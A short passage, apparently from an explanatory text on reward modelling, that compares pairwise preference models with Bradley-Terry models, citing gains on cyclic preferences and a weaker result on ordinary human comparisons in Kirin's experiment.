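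The gain from a pairwise model depends on how often preferences fail to fit a single score. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* reports that its model predicted cyclic preferences better than Bradley-Terry models trained from the same 2-billion-parameter Gemma. On the ordinary human comparisons in Kirin's experiment, scoring both replies together was not clearly better than scoring each one separately.
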